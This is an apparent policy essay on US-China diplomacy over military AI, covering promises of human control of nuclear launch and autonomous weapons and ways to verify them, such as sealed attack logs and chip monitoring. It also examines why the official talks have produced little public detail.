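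Analysts sometimes infer from the way the Chinese Communist Party runs the armed forces that it will be restrained in using autonomous weapons. The Party insists on central command, and political officers share authority with commanders, so it might seem unlikely to let a machine act alone. But the same desire for control could favor autonomous weapons, since a leader who distrusts his officers may prefer software that carries out instructions exactly. The purges of senior commanders since 2023 would support either interpretation.

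China's policy on nuclear weapons is a little clearer. China has long said that it will never use them first and that its nuclear forces act only on orders from the Central Military Commission. These positions and the Lima statement make it very unlikely that Beijing wants a machine to order a launch. But the Pentagon has reported for several years that China is building early-warning systems that would let it fire back before incoming missiles land. Chinese leaders would then have minutes to judge an alarm and would rely more on the software that raised it, for which China has published no rules.

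| Decision | What the leaders promised | US rules | China's published position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of nuclear weapons | Human control, in the Lima statement | A human "in the loop"; a statute protects the principle | Human control, on orders from the Central Military Commission |
| Nuclear warning and advice | Nothing | The 2022 policy requires human involvement | Nothing specific |
| Attacks by autonomous weapons | Prudence; by Bessent's account, human involvement | Human judgment and senior reviews, with exemptions and waivers | Human control, with no public procedure |
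| Software that recommends targets | Prudence | Mostly outside Directive 3000.09 | Nothing specific |
| Launch of a major operation | By Bessent's account, human involvement | Orders come through the chain of command; no specific AI rule | The Central Military Commission has command |

### How rules at home affect promises abroad

A leader can easily promise another government what domestic law already requires, because the military doesn't have to change its plans and contractors don't lose orders. Such a promise is also easier to believe. To secretly remove people from the nuclear chain of command, the Pentagon would have to get around its lawyers, its trainers and probably a congressional committee, and someone might leak the plan to the press. China can see these public checks and use them to judge whether the United States is likely to keep its word.

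A promise to keep following an existing policy is credible but changes very little, as with Biden's nuclear promise in Lima. China did gain a commitment addressed to it, which a later president would find more awkward to abandon than an internal policy.

Exemptions and waivers show how far a president can go before the armed forces object. In one of Bessent's versions of the Shenzhen understanding, humans must be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Read strictly, that goes further than Directive 3000.09. If the rule were put in writing, American negotiators would probably ask for the same exemption for ship defences that the directive contains, and perhaps for its waiver too.

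China would have good reason to reject an agreement that kept the waiver. A war over Taiwan would create an urgent military need, so the United States could suspend the rule in the conflict where China most wanted it to apply. The Pentagon would be reluctant to give up the waiver in exchange for a Chinese promise it couldn't verify. Negotiators might more easily agree on a short list of actions that no waiver could cover, starting with nuclear launch.

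A promise to another government can also lead to a rule at home. If Trump wanted the Shenzhen understanding to have practical effect, he could have Hegseth write it into the revised directive, which needs no vote in Congress. Xi could issue a similar order through the Central Military Commission. Publishing the rule would matter more in China's case, because it would give foreign governments their first Chinese rule to compare with what Chinese forces do.

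### Is it unwise to bind oneself alone?

Opponents argue that legal limits would bind the United States but not China. In a strait where both sides jam radio links, American drones that need an operator's approval to attack would go home or circle until someone shot them down, while Chinese drones without such a rule kept attacking. Some senior American military leaders have argued that the country may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do, according to the Congressional Research Service. Trump has said more generally that "whoever wins AI wins", Lonergan reports.

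Opponents can also argue that American law is public and Congress can enforce it, whereas China could drop a rule without anyone outside noticing. They can add that a country that has already restricted itself has less to offer in negotiations in exchange for the other side's restraint.

The argument against a ban is weak for nuclear launch. The United States keeps submarines at sea that could retaliate after a surprise attack, so it doesn't need a computer to fire first. If China handed its launch decision to a machine, copying China would make Americans less safe. A ban would therefore do the United States almost no harm, even if China cheated. It also has little value as a bargaining chip, because Beijing has no reason to make concessions to stop something Washington would never do.

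It is stronger for autonomous weapons in battle, though much depends on the rule. Testing and record-keeping make weapons more reliable, and a sensible commander would want both even if no rule required them. The supervision requirement in the Senate committee's text is harder to judge. If a weapon only has to allow supervision while its radio works, the Navy could still use it under jamming. If someone must be able to step in throughout the attack, the Navy would have to give up some weapons it might need.

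Supporters of going first can point to biological weapons. In November 1969 Richard Nixon renounced them without waiting for Moscow, partly because his advisers saw little military use for them. This helped bring about the 1972 treaty that bans them. Most countries have kept the rule that his example helped create, but the Soviet Union, the rival that mattered most to Washington, joined the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme. The United States could tolerate the cheating because it had other ways to deter an attack.

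The same reasoning suggests that the United States should act alone on limits it would want even if China ignored them, and negotiate over those that would lose it a battle if China didn't follow them too. Congress could also make the riskier limits easier to undo. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules on autonomous weapons could expire after a year or two, so that legislators have to review them. A stronger version of this idea would let the president suspend a limit after certifying that a rival had fielded the restricted weapon. That would give China a reason to hold back, but American intelligence agencies would have to determine what a Chinese drone does after it loses contact with its operator.

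## Can a promise of human control be checked?

American intelligence agencies could not tell from a photograph of a Chinese drone whether it attacks on its own after losing contact with its operator. They would need its software, its orders or its wreckage. No known method can prove in advance that a weapon will always wait for a person's approval. Scientists have designed a way to check individual attacks afterwards, but no government is known to have adopted it. A few promises, including the one about launching nuclear weapons, are worth having even if nobody can check them.

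### Why missiles are easier to check

A missile silo takes months to build and stays where it is, so analysts can find and count silos using satellites. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes how counting missiles was harder in the early 1960s, when the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for nuclear missiles and space flight. The United States wanted to inspect both before it would freeze missile numbers, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, Soviet missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from a few well-known sites. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. American satellites had also improved, but Vaynman and Volpe think it mattered more that missiles and space rockets no longer looked alike.

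The same drone can require an operator's command to fire or fire without one, depending on its software. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, warned that conversion could be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch". Inspectors could read a drone's code and correctly confirm that it can't fire without an operator's command, but if a technician loaded a different version the next day, their findings would no longer apply.

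*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that experts also can't yet read the inner workings of a neural network well enough to agree on what it will do. This is a serious problem for predicting a weapon's mistakes, but less so for checking human control, because the step at which the weapon waits for a command can be in ordinary software outside the network, where an engineer could find it. The main obstacles to checking that step are the secrecy of the software and the possibility that a later update could change it.

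Nuclear command is harder still to inspect, because the evidence is inside some of both countries' most secret buildings. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, calls any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command "fundamentally unverifiable". Satellite images can't reveal code, and a government could disguise its code's purpose even if it let inspectors read it.

Inspectors would also have to decide what to look for. Lin imagines a warning system that runs without people until its recommendation reaches a national leader, who then decides knowing only what the software reports. In November 1979, a training tape loaded into an American warning computer caused a false alarm. Lin argues that an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the tape for an attack, because a realistic exercise supplies the same data as a real one. So besides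 counting the people in the room, an inspector would need to find out whether officers had another source of information and enough time to use it.

### How much inspection is enough?

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that a country often refuses to open its bases, even though this could prove its honesty, because inspectors would learn more than whether the country is complying. An inspector checking a base for banned missiles also learns where the fuel is, how alert the guards are and which roads lead in. Coe and Vaynman think this is missing from the usual explanation for why rivals rarely limit their weapons, which is that each fears the other will cheat in secret.

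Inspectors therefore need enough access that a country thinking of cheating would expect them to notice. But if the access reveals too many weaknesses, the inspecting country may exploit them, by attacking or building up its forces, rather than keep the deal. Coe and Vaynman show that a deal is possible only if deterring cheating takes no more access than is safe to give. Sometimes satellites and spies can detect cheating without any access. Between the world wars the great powers managed to limit battleships, which foreign intelligence services could watch in the shipyards, but not armies or air forces.

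Iraq shows how this problem can lead to war. By 1996 it had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow him. The United States took the obstruction as a sign of guilt and invaded in 2003. Similarly, if China refused to let Americans inspect a nuclear command post, they could not tell from the refusal whether China was hiding an automated launch system or only keeping the command post itself secret.

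An example with invented numbers shows how the two requirements can conflict. Suppose a country would gain 10 by secretly letting its drones attack without approval. If its rival found out, it would keep that gain but lose 30. If the chance of detection is *p*, the country gains 10 − 30*p* on average by cheating, which falls to zero when *p* is one in three. Detection has to be at least that likely to deter cheating.

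Suppose also that the deal is worth 5 to each country, but that each would lose 6 in secrecy from inspections good enough to catch one cheat in three. Both would end up 1 worse off than without a deal, so they wouldn't sign, even though both wanted restraint. If engineers found a method that caught the same share of cheats and reduced the loss to 2, each country would gain 3 and the deal could go ahead.

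In a war, with both sides jamming radio links, the gain from cheating might rise to 25. The penalty for getting caught might fall to 20, because two countries that are already fighting have few ways left to punish each other. A country would then gain by cheating even if it were certain to be caught. Coe and Vaynman's model covers rivals who can still threaten each other with an arms race or an attack, and that threat has little force once they are at war.

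Real governments have no such numbers and have to argue about what is good enough. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both figures were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, and neither came from a seismologist, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*. The treaty the two governments signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspections. Opponents of an AI agreement could use the same kind of doubt to defeat it, by treating every conceivable way of cheating as proof that nobody can check anything.

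### Telling one use from another

Some technologies are much harder to inspect safely than others. Vaynman and Volpe compared how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian versions of 24 technologies, and how widely armed forces and businesses use each one. Inspectors have to look closely when the versions look alike, which exposes many unrelated secrets if the technology is widely used.

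Vaynman and Volpe place technologies with both problems in a "dead zone", which includes drones, cyber weapons and modern spacecraft. Governments have reached almost no agreements to limit them. The main exception is the ban on biological weapons, which has no standing inspection system.

The superpowers held three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons in about a decade, and all of them failed. The talks show how hard it is to agree on limits when a weapon is difficult to tell apart from peaceful technology and inspections could reveal too much. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock with it to wreck it. In talks that began in 1978, the Soviets kept asking for the American Space Shuttle to count as a weapon. The Americans insisted that it was not one, but couldn't work out how to prove it. The Reagan administration later concluded that a comprehensive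 ban was impossible to verify, and that inspections would reveal too much about its other space systems.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, similarly objects that Washington and Beijing have both treated AI as a kind of weapon that inspectors could count and cap, when it is a general-purpose capability with uses throughout the economy.

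Checking for human control poses a difficulty beyond distinguishing military from civilian uses. Everyone can agree that a drone carrying a missile is a weapon but still dispute whether it is operating under human control or autonomously, and they can't tell which from its shape or the factory that made it.

### What each method could show

| Method | What it could show | What it could not show |
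|---|---|---|
| Exchange of doctrine | What each government says its rules are | Whether officers follow them |
| Demonstration | That a weapon can wait for approval | That it always does, or will after an update |
| Sealed log of approvals | That a command came before a particular shot | Whether the operator understood the target |
| Notice of tests | That a large trial is coming | Who or what chooses the targets in it |
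| Joint or observed exercise | How one system behaves on the day | How other systems behave in a war |
| Monitoring of AI chips | Whether data centres are doing the work their owners declared | Whether a person approves a strike |

Exchanging doctrine is the easiest of these. All five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have endorsed human control in some form. In May 2026 the Trump administration repeated the American commitment to keep a human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions. But according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, the nuclear powers had no shared definitions in July, and the major ones were not discussing how to put the principle into practice. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (Daniel Remler and Jacob Stokes, CNAS, 2026) proposes that American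 and Chinese experts agree on what the promise means in concrete terms.

Either government could lie in such an exchange, but a detailed lie is riskier than a vague one. If Chinese officers said that two people in separate places must confirm every missile warning, American intelligence agencies would know what to look for. A defector or an intercepted order could then contradict the claim.

In a demonstration, Chinese officers might watch an American operator receive a target, study it and approve the strike. They would learn that the weapon can work this way, which they probably knew already. They would learn more by inspecting the hardware. CSET's *AI Verification* suggests that inspectors look for AI chips inside a system and trace what those chips control. According to *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025), the absence of such a chip would be strong evidence that a drone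 can't act alone. Finding one would prove little, because a drone with a human operator may use the same chip to steer during the last seconds of flight.

### Sealed records of each attack

The most developed proposal is to check attacks after they happen instead of checking weapons in advance. Gubrud and Altmann outlined it in 2013, and Altmann refined it in *Verification Is Possible* (2024).

Suppose an operator approves a strike. The control station saves a file containing the video shown on the operator's screen, a video of the operator's hands, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. A program converts this file into a hash, a short string of characters. Changing a single bit of the file would produce a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. A "glass box", a device named for its public design, stores the hash and the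 time.

The control station also sends the hash to a glass box on the drone. The box separately records that the drone fired at 12 seconds past noon. The army keeps the videos. An international organisation periodically collects the hashes, which reveal nothing about the battle. If someone later alleges that the drone acted alone, the organisation asks for the original file and computes its hash again. A match shows that the army has not edited the file. The times show that the command came before the shot, and the copy of the hash on the drone shows that the drone and the control station were in contact.

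The army would hand over its videos only once they no longer mattered to the fighting, perhaps months later. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible, because armed forces already record their remote attacks. The Senate's draft defence bill would require American autonomous weapons to keep records anyway.

This is the only method in the table that provides much evidence about the quality of human control. If the files show an operator approving one strike after another within seconds, investigators can see that the approval was a formality. Negotiators would still have to agree on how long a proper review takes.

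The sealed log has several weaknesses:

- **False records.** The hash proves that nobody changed the file after sealing it. If a program approved the strike and supplied a convincing fake video of an operator, the hash would match perfectly. Altmann accepts that researchers need to study cheating systematically.
- **Missing weapons.** A drone without a glass box leaves no record, so inspectors would also need some way to find unregistered drones.
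- **Jamming.** No operator can approve a strike over a dead radio link, so the scheme would rule out weapons built to keep attacking after they lose contact.
- **A custodian.** Somebody has to hold the hashes, and Washington and Beijing have no organisation that both would trust with them.

A voluntary version would be easier to start. Altmann suggests that governments could use sealed records as a confidence-building measure, with a trusted intermediary holding the hashes. If an American drone fired on a Chinese patrol boat, Washington could send the hash of its recording through the incident channel within minutes and release the recording later. Beijing would know that nobody had edited the recording after the hash was made. It still might not believe that the shot was an accident, but it would have better evidence than an official's word.

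### Tests, exercises and wreckage

Gubrud and Altmann think that a powerful autonomous weapon would need long trials, which would be hard to hide. The two governments could warn each other of such trials, much as India and Pakistan do for ballistic missile tests. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* recommends revisiting the rules on notice of exercises to cover autonomous systems. A warning would stop a rival from mistaking 200 drone boats leaving port for the start of an invasion, but it wouldn't show whether a person or software was steering them. Engineers can also do much of their testing in simulators, which satellites can't detect.

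Observers at a military exercise could learn more. Altmann would like them to attend manoeuvres, as European countries already allow under an agreement called the Vienna Document. The most useful test they could request would be jamming a drone's radio link to see whether it flew home, circled or attacked. The host could cheat by installing software that keeps the drone under human control just for the test, although letting the observers pick the drone at random would make this harder. The bigger problem is that the observers would also learn how to jam the drone.

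Joint exercises suit the incident channel better. Officials from both countries could invent an accident, send the alert and time the reply. The test would show whether the channel works, and neither side would have to reveal a weapon.

During a war, investigators can collect evidence without anyone's permission. Kallenborn lists several signs that a drone is operating without human control. It may react faster than a person could, or hundreds of drones may adapt to events together when no plausible number of operators could be directing them. Investigators can also examine drones that crash or are shot down. If a drone had no way to receive commands during flight, that would be strong evidence of autonomy. Recovered flight logs and images might also show how it selected its target.

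Military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and a swarm following routes set before take-off can look more independent than it is. In March 2021 a UN report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the Kargu-2 that way, but acknowledged that Turkish systems were capable of it. The dispute was over what the software had been doing, and the public evidence did not settle it.

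### Why watching computer chips would not settle the matter

Much of the recent technical work on checking AI agreements is about how one country could know that another is not training or running very large AI models in breach of an agreed rule, which is a different promise from human control. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. That many chips need large buildings and a lot of electricity, so they are easier to find than code.

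Baker and colleagues propose six separate ways to check such rules. Three rely on equipment: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between them, and sensors that measure signals such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews with staff and intelligence work. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared computing was what its owner said it was, and that nobody was hiding an undeclared data centre. Baker and colleagues think governments could eventually be confident of both, but warn that a determined state could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

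Some of that research is now under way. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports measurements of the power used by an Nvidia H200, a chip common in AI data centres. The researchers collected 930 genuine five-second recordings and 680 adversarial ones, covering 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of computing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) addresses a subtler form of cheating, in which the owner claims that a chip is only answering users' requests but also uses it for bursts of training. Checking chips in a foreign data centre, whose owner may be trying to deceive the inspectors, would be much harder than checking one on a test bench.

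Even perfect monitoring of AI chips would not verify human control of weapons. A power meter might show that a chip is running a model, but not whether an officer reads the model's advice before ordering a strike. A drone carries its own small computer, far below the scale this monitoring covers. Two countries could obey every limit on training large models while letting their drones choose targets and fire without a person's approval, or they could require that approval without limiting training.

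Rules on training still matter for the AI dialogue, since Bessent has emphasised testing advanced models. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by Chinese and Western researchers, explores how far the two countries could cooperate on checking such commitments. The two countries would face the same conflict between openness and secrecy. Daley considers an agreement to declare large training runs in advance, and notes that one data centre may serve a chatbot company, an intelligence agency and the armed forces. Its records could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

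Daley also argues that better analysis could make a deal harder to reach. AI tools might detect a forbidden training run in a small amount of data, but they might also detect military secrets in it. The inspected country would then hand over less, its rival would become more suspicious and ask for more, and the two could end up further from an agreement. Daley wants inspection systems that release only the answer to one agreed question and let the inspected country confirm that they released nothing else. No one yet knows whether such a system can be built to withstand a hostile government.

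The methods in this work that rely on people carry over best to weapons. A technician who knows that a command post approves strikes automatically can report it, however few chips are involved. Changing a drone's settings takes only a few people, but preparing a whole force to fight without human approval means writing manuals and training crews, so more people could talk. But Beijing would probably learn more about American practice this way than Washington would about Chinese practice, because an American whistleblower can go to Congress or a newspaper, while a Chinese officer who did anything similar would face far greater danger.

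### Which pledges need no checking?

Governments regularly respect some weapons bans that have no system for checking compliance. Gubrud and Altmann cite the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets, on weapons whose fragments don't show up on X-rays, and on blinding lasers. A likely reason for this compliance is that an army gains little by breaking the bans. In the invented example, if cheating gained nothing instead of 10, the required chance of detection would be zero.

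The promise that a person will decide whether to launch nuclear weapons fits this description well. Lin finds that nobody has seriously proposed giving that decision to a computer. A leader who did so would risk a war started by a malfunction and would hand much of his own power to whoever maintained the machine. The hardest historical case is the Soviet Union, which feared in the 1980s that an American strike could kill its leaders before they gave any order. Soviet engineers considered a fully automatic system for striking back, but by most accounts the system they built, Perimeter, left the last step to officers in a bunker.

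The European Leadership Network (2025) reasonably objects that one country may misread another's intentions even if both are keeping the promise, because nobody can easily verify that humans have the final say. In a crisis, an American president who suspected that Chinese missiles would launch automatically might act differently from one who didn't. A promise without inspections does little to remove that suspicion. But the suspicion would exist without the promise too, and countries give up almost nothing by making it.

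The argument from self-interest is weaker for pledges about activities further from the launch decision. A country that might lose its missiles within minutes has a reason to let software judge warnings faster than people can. A pledge to keep people involved in "informing" the decision would therefore benefit from checking, but it is one of the hardest to check. Lin is even more doubtful about any promise not to use AI to find a rival's hidden submarines. Finding them could give a country a decisive advantage, and its rival could not tell whether it was trying. He advises each government to restrain its own riskiest uses of AI in nuclear forces instead, whether or not others do the same.

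Bessent's version of the Shenzhen understanding that covers launching a major operation is more or less self-enforcing, since neither president would want a computer to start a war. His version covering "any military decisions" would not be, because a commander could win a battle by breaking it and the other side might never be able to prove he had.

Rivals sometimes sign agreements with little monitoring. In a recent book, Vaynman argues that countries that have relied on informal understandings may write down a lightly monitored agreement when political change makes the future uncertain. The United States and China have relied on informal understandings about AI since their leaders met in Lima in 2024, and an American president who had no part in them will take office in January 2029.

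For battlefield weapons, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments regulate what machines do rather than how they work. For example, a rule could limit how close armed drones may come to the other side's crewed ships, and radar on the ships could check compliance. But Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that a country can respond to a violation only after it has happened, and by then the drone may be close enough to fire.

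## Why do the talks produce so little public substance?

The United States and China agree most easily on restraints they would observe anyway, and they avoid limits on weapons that either might want in a war. This explains most of what they have published about military AI, but not why they have said so little about harmless matters, such as who will answer the incident channel. Poor organisation probably accounts for some of that silence. Disputes over chips, Taiwan and numbers of nuclear weapons have also hindered the talks, though they did not stop the presidents from agreeing in Lima.

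Each of the common explanations predicts something different, and the table sets them against the meetings since 2024.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Meeting that fits | Meeting that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two sides want different things | No results unless Washington eases chip controls | Geneva, May 2024 | Lima, November 2024 |
| Other disputes get in the way | No nuclear agreement during a row over Taiwan | The second Geneva round, which never took place | Lima |
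| Each hopes to win the race | Promises only where neither side wants to act | Lima | Washington, September 2026: a harmless channel, but no details |
| The wrong officials attend | Leaders agree, then nobody follows up | Geneva | New York, September 2026: senior negotiators, but still few details |
| Vague words suit both leaders | Both publicise a loose promise | Washington, September 2026 | Shenzhen, November 2026: only Washington did |

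### Chips

Washington wants to discuss the risks of AI, Beijing wants relief from American export controls, and neither will give the other what it wants. The Geneva meeting fits this explanation, since the Americans had ruled out bargaining over the controls and the meeting ended without a result. But six months later Xi endorsed human control over nuclear weapons without any publicly known concession on chips, so the dispute does not block all progress.

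In Trump's second term, China can buy Nvidia's H200, a chip one tier below the company's best, under licence. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese buyers had ordered few of them while China built up its own chip industry, AsiaOne reported. The low number of orders casts doubt on the idea that Beijing is withholding promises on AI mainly to get chips, though it may be holding out for better ones or object to the controls as a matter of status.

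Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, advised both governments in September to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Washington moved to tighten chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, but Trump and Xi still discussed AI there. There is no public record of the separate session that both governments had promised for November. The new restrictions may be part of the reason, though no public evidence connects the two.

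Shandong columnist Chen Xia predicted before the September summit that it would produce "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and no American compromise on technology (Asia Times, 2026). The published outcomes on AI largely matched his prediction, offering China nothing on chips.

### Taiwan, trade and nuclear numbers

In July 2024 China suspended its nuclear arms control talks with the United States, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan. The two governments had held only one round, the previous November, and disagreed widely. The United States had about 3,700 warheads in its stockpile and China about 600, and China says that the countries with the largest arsenals should cut first.

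The suspension closed the most obvious forum for working out what human control of nuclear weapons means in practice. Biden and Xi still issued the Lima statement four months later. It sets no limit on the number of weapons and requires no inspections, so Xi could endorse it without reopening the argument over arsenals. A dispute over Taiwan can evidently stop detailed work by officials without preventing the presidents from agreeing on a brief statement.

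China made a similar choice in August 2022, when it cancelled several military dialogues and suspended climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then House speaker, visited Taiwan. It could do the same to the AI dialogue. Harding (2026) reports in *Xi Comes to Washington*, a Heritage Foundation brief, that a White House review was holding up an arms package for Taiwan worth more than $14 billion. Trump has called such sales "a very good negotiating chip." No public evidence shows that he has traded arms sales for a promise on AI. If he approves the package, outsiders will learn whether the incident channel can survive a dispute over Taiwan.

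Trade has probably helped the AI talks in 2026, because it gave Bessent and He Lifeng a reason to keep meeting, but it has not made either government willing to concede much. Hsiao (2026), in *Priorities for Sustaining Stability in U.S.-China Relations*, describes a "tactical truce" that both governments value as time to prepare for the next round of competition, partly by reducing their dependence on each other. Governments with that aim would want frequent, friendly meetings and few commitments, which is roughly what they have had in 2026.

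### Keeping options open

In May, according to Geopolitechs, Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was "a little hard" to propose them "when we are competing with each other".

Qi Haotian makes a more pessimistic version of the argument in the collection by Xiao and colleagues. Rivals often arm because each fears the other, and reassurance can then help. Qi thinks fear is only part of the motive here, because each country also hopes AI will shift the balance in its favour. Reassurance doesn't remove that hope, so a Chinese general who became certain that America meant no harm would still want better drones.

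If this explanation is right, the two governments will make firm promises only about things neither wants to do. The Lima meeting fits, because the presidents were specific about nuclear launch but promised only prudence about drones and targeting software, which both countries want.

Each government can also find figures that give it a reason to keep racing. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) cites data showing that the best American models led the best Chinese ones by only 2.7 per cent in March. Bloomberg Intelligence measured a larger gap that shrank quickly, from about 15 per cent early in the year to 9 per cent in May and 3 per cent after a DeepSeek release in September, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

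The size of the gap in AI capability is a poor guide to which government wants to talk. Bessent has said the talks are happening because the United States is ahead, while Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times think Washington asked for them because it fears falling behind. The governments' agreements so far are better evidence of their motives, and they mostly fit the competitive one. The incident channel is an exception, because neither military would lose an advantage if the governments published which office takes the calls and what counts as a serious incident.

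### Who is in the room

Ryan Hass, a former White House official who now runs the China centre at Brookings, calls the Biden administration's one attempt at an AI dialogue "shambolic". He blames poor diplomatic preparation, which let the two delegations arrive in Geneva with different expectations of the agenda (Brookings, *From Geneva*, 2026).

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds a deeper problem it calls the "expertise-authority gap", in which the officials who understand advanced models are not the ones who can make decisions about them. The main American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examines models under voluntary agreements and cannot stop a company from releasing one. In April 2026 the White House pushed out the center's new director after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly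 told the center to pause publishing its evaluations. China has no comparable agency. Its AI safety association is a network of institutions that does no testing itself, though several of its members do.

If this gap were the main obstacle, leaders would reach agreements that then lapsed because nobody could carry them forward. Geneva and Lima both fit that pattern. The Asia Society observes that the Geneva channel did not survive the change of president, but the handover cannot be the whole reason, because Biden's officials never held a second round in the eight months he had left after Geneva.

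The gap in authority matters most for talks about testing commercial models. For weapons, the Pentagon and China's Central Military Commission already have the necessary authority. The two governments have chosen to keep both institutions in the background of the AI talks, and either president could reverse that choice with an order. The Asia Society notes that China's foreign and commerce ministries have no power to make the military comply.

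Using senior negotiators has not been enough to produce public detail. Bessent and He secured the incident channel within days, but more than two months later the governments had not published how it would work.

### Words that suit both leaders

A vague promise lets a president announce progress without having to defend a concession. Chen accused Washington of wanting "maximum political gain at minimum cost", and expected Trump's friendliness to fade after the midterm elections in early November. According to Fudan University's summary, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, also sees an AI dialogue as at best a way to dress up a summit.

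The timing of announcements supports them. Under Trump, the two governments have made nearly all their AI announcements within days of a presidential meeting. In September, each government also got to use its own name for the dialogue at home.

Shenzhen is harder to explain this way, because the midterms were over and only Washington claimed the success. A loose promise about military decisions may have been useful to both leaders, but Xi did not publicise it. Eight days after Bessent's interview, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. In May, by contrast, Beijing had formally announced the new dialogue, while Trump and Bessent had only mentioned it in interviews.

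The sentence agreed in Lima is even harder to explain as a bid for headlines. Biden had no election ahead of him, and his officials had spent more than a year negotiating that one sentence. They could have got a headline sooner by accepting weaker wording. Biden may have wanted a legacy, but his officials also seem to have cared what the sentence said.

### What Chinese analysts blame

Chinese analysts mostly blame the United States for how little the talks have produced. Xiao argues that the obstacles are more political than technical, because the United States asks to discuss shared risks while expanding sanctions and treating Chinese AI as a threat. The Fudan analysts blame political divisions in the United States, its hard-line consensus on China, and disagreements between its agencies.

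Cai Cuihong, also at Fudan, says China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. A Chinese official who shared this view would have good reason not to sign anything that looked like acceptance of Bessent's plan to spread American practices and values.

These analysts say much less about Chinese secrecy or the army's absence from the talks. Scholars at Chinese universities cannot criticise Beijing as freely as Americans criticise Washington, so their silence is weak evidence that these factors matter little. Xiao comes closest to criticising Beijing when she writes that it has yet to set out a clear public agenda for the dialogue, and that this has let the United States shape much of the story. The lack of a public Chinese agenda helps explain why outsiders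 know the Shenzhen understanding only in Bessent's words.

### Is the real substance private?

Governments publish only part of what they negotiate. Outsiders knew little about the work on the Lima statement until the presidents issued it. In August 2024, while that work was going on, Sullivan met Zhang Youxia, then a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, in Beijing. The meeting gave him at least one private chance to raise AI with the leaders of China's armed forces.

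The two governments may also have discussed more in 2026 than they disclosed. Before Trump's trip to Beijing, The Wall Street Journal reported, in an account relayed by Fudan University, that they were considering three risks for their agenda: failures of advanced models, large attacks by non-state groups using open models, and autonomous weapons that behave in uncontrolled ways. Neither government mentioned autonomous weapons in its public account of the trip. If they did discuss the subject privately, Bessent's announcement in November was less of a change than it seemed.

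But well-placed people on both sides describe a long gap in the talks. Remler, who had taken part in the Geneva talks, wrote with Stokes for CNAS in early May 2026 that no discussions on AI had followed the Busan meeting. Xiao wrote in September that the two countries had not had an official conversation about AI in more than two years. Secret talks are still possible, but both Remler and Xiao would have had to be unaware of them.

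Two governments would find it difficult to keep a limit on weapons secret, because commanders would need new orders and crews would need new training. They could much more easily keep quiet about a list of telephone contacts or a private assurance between presidents. If the talks have produced anything of substance that remains unpublished, it is probably of this second kind.

### The unofficial talks

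Much of the detailed discussion has taken place outside formal government talks. In Track 2 meetings, people outside government, many of them former officials, try out ideas without committing either state to them. Track 1.5 meetings also include serving officials.

The best-known Track 2 dialogue on military AI began after a conference in Beijing in July 2019, when Brookings approached Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, about holding regular talks with Tsinghua University. Fu and John Allen, a retired American general who then ran Brookings, led the early rounds. The participants discussed human oversight, targets that AI weapons should never attack and data they should not use, the South China Morning Post reported. Two foundations, Berggruen and Minderoo, have funded the talks, and the delegations have met in neutral countries, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork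 for US-China AI dialogue*. The talks moved online during the pandemic.

Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, explained the reasoning behind it in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). He thought rules for nuclear weapons had begun between the two superpowers and then spread to other countries, and that rules for AI might do the same.

The participants soon found that they were using the same words differently, so they began a glossary. This work can be slow. They published the first version in August 2024, almost five years after the first round, then added nine terms in March 2025 and one in January 2026. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) describes two parallel glossaries, one by the American experts and one by the Chinese. The experts chose to keep separate definitions even though they had no power to bind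 their governments.

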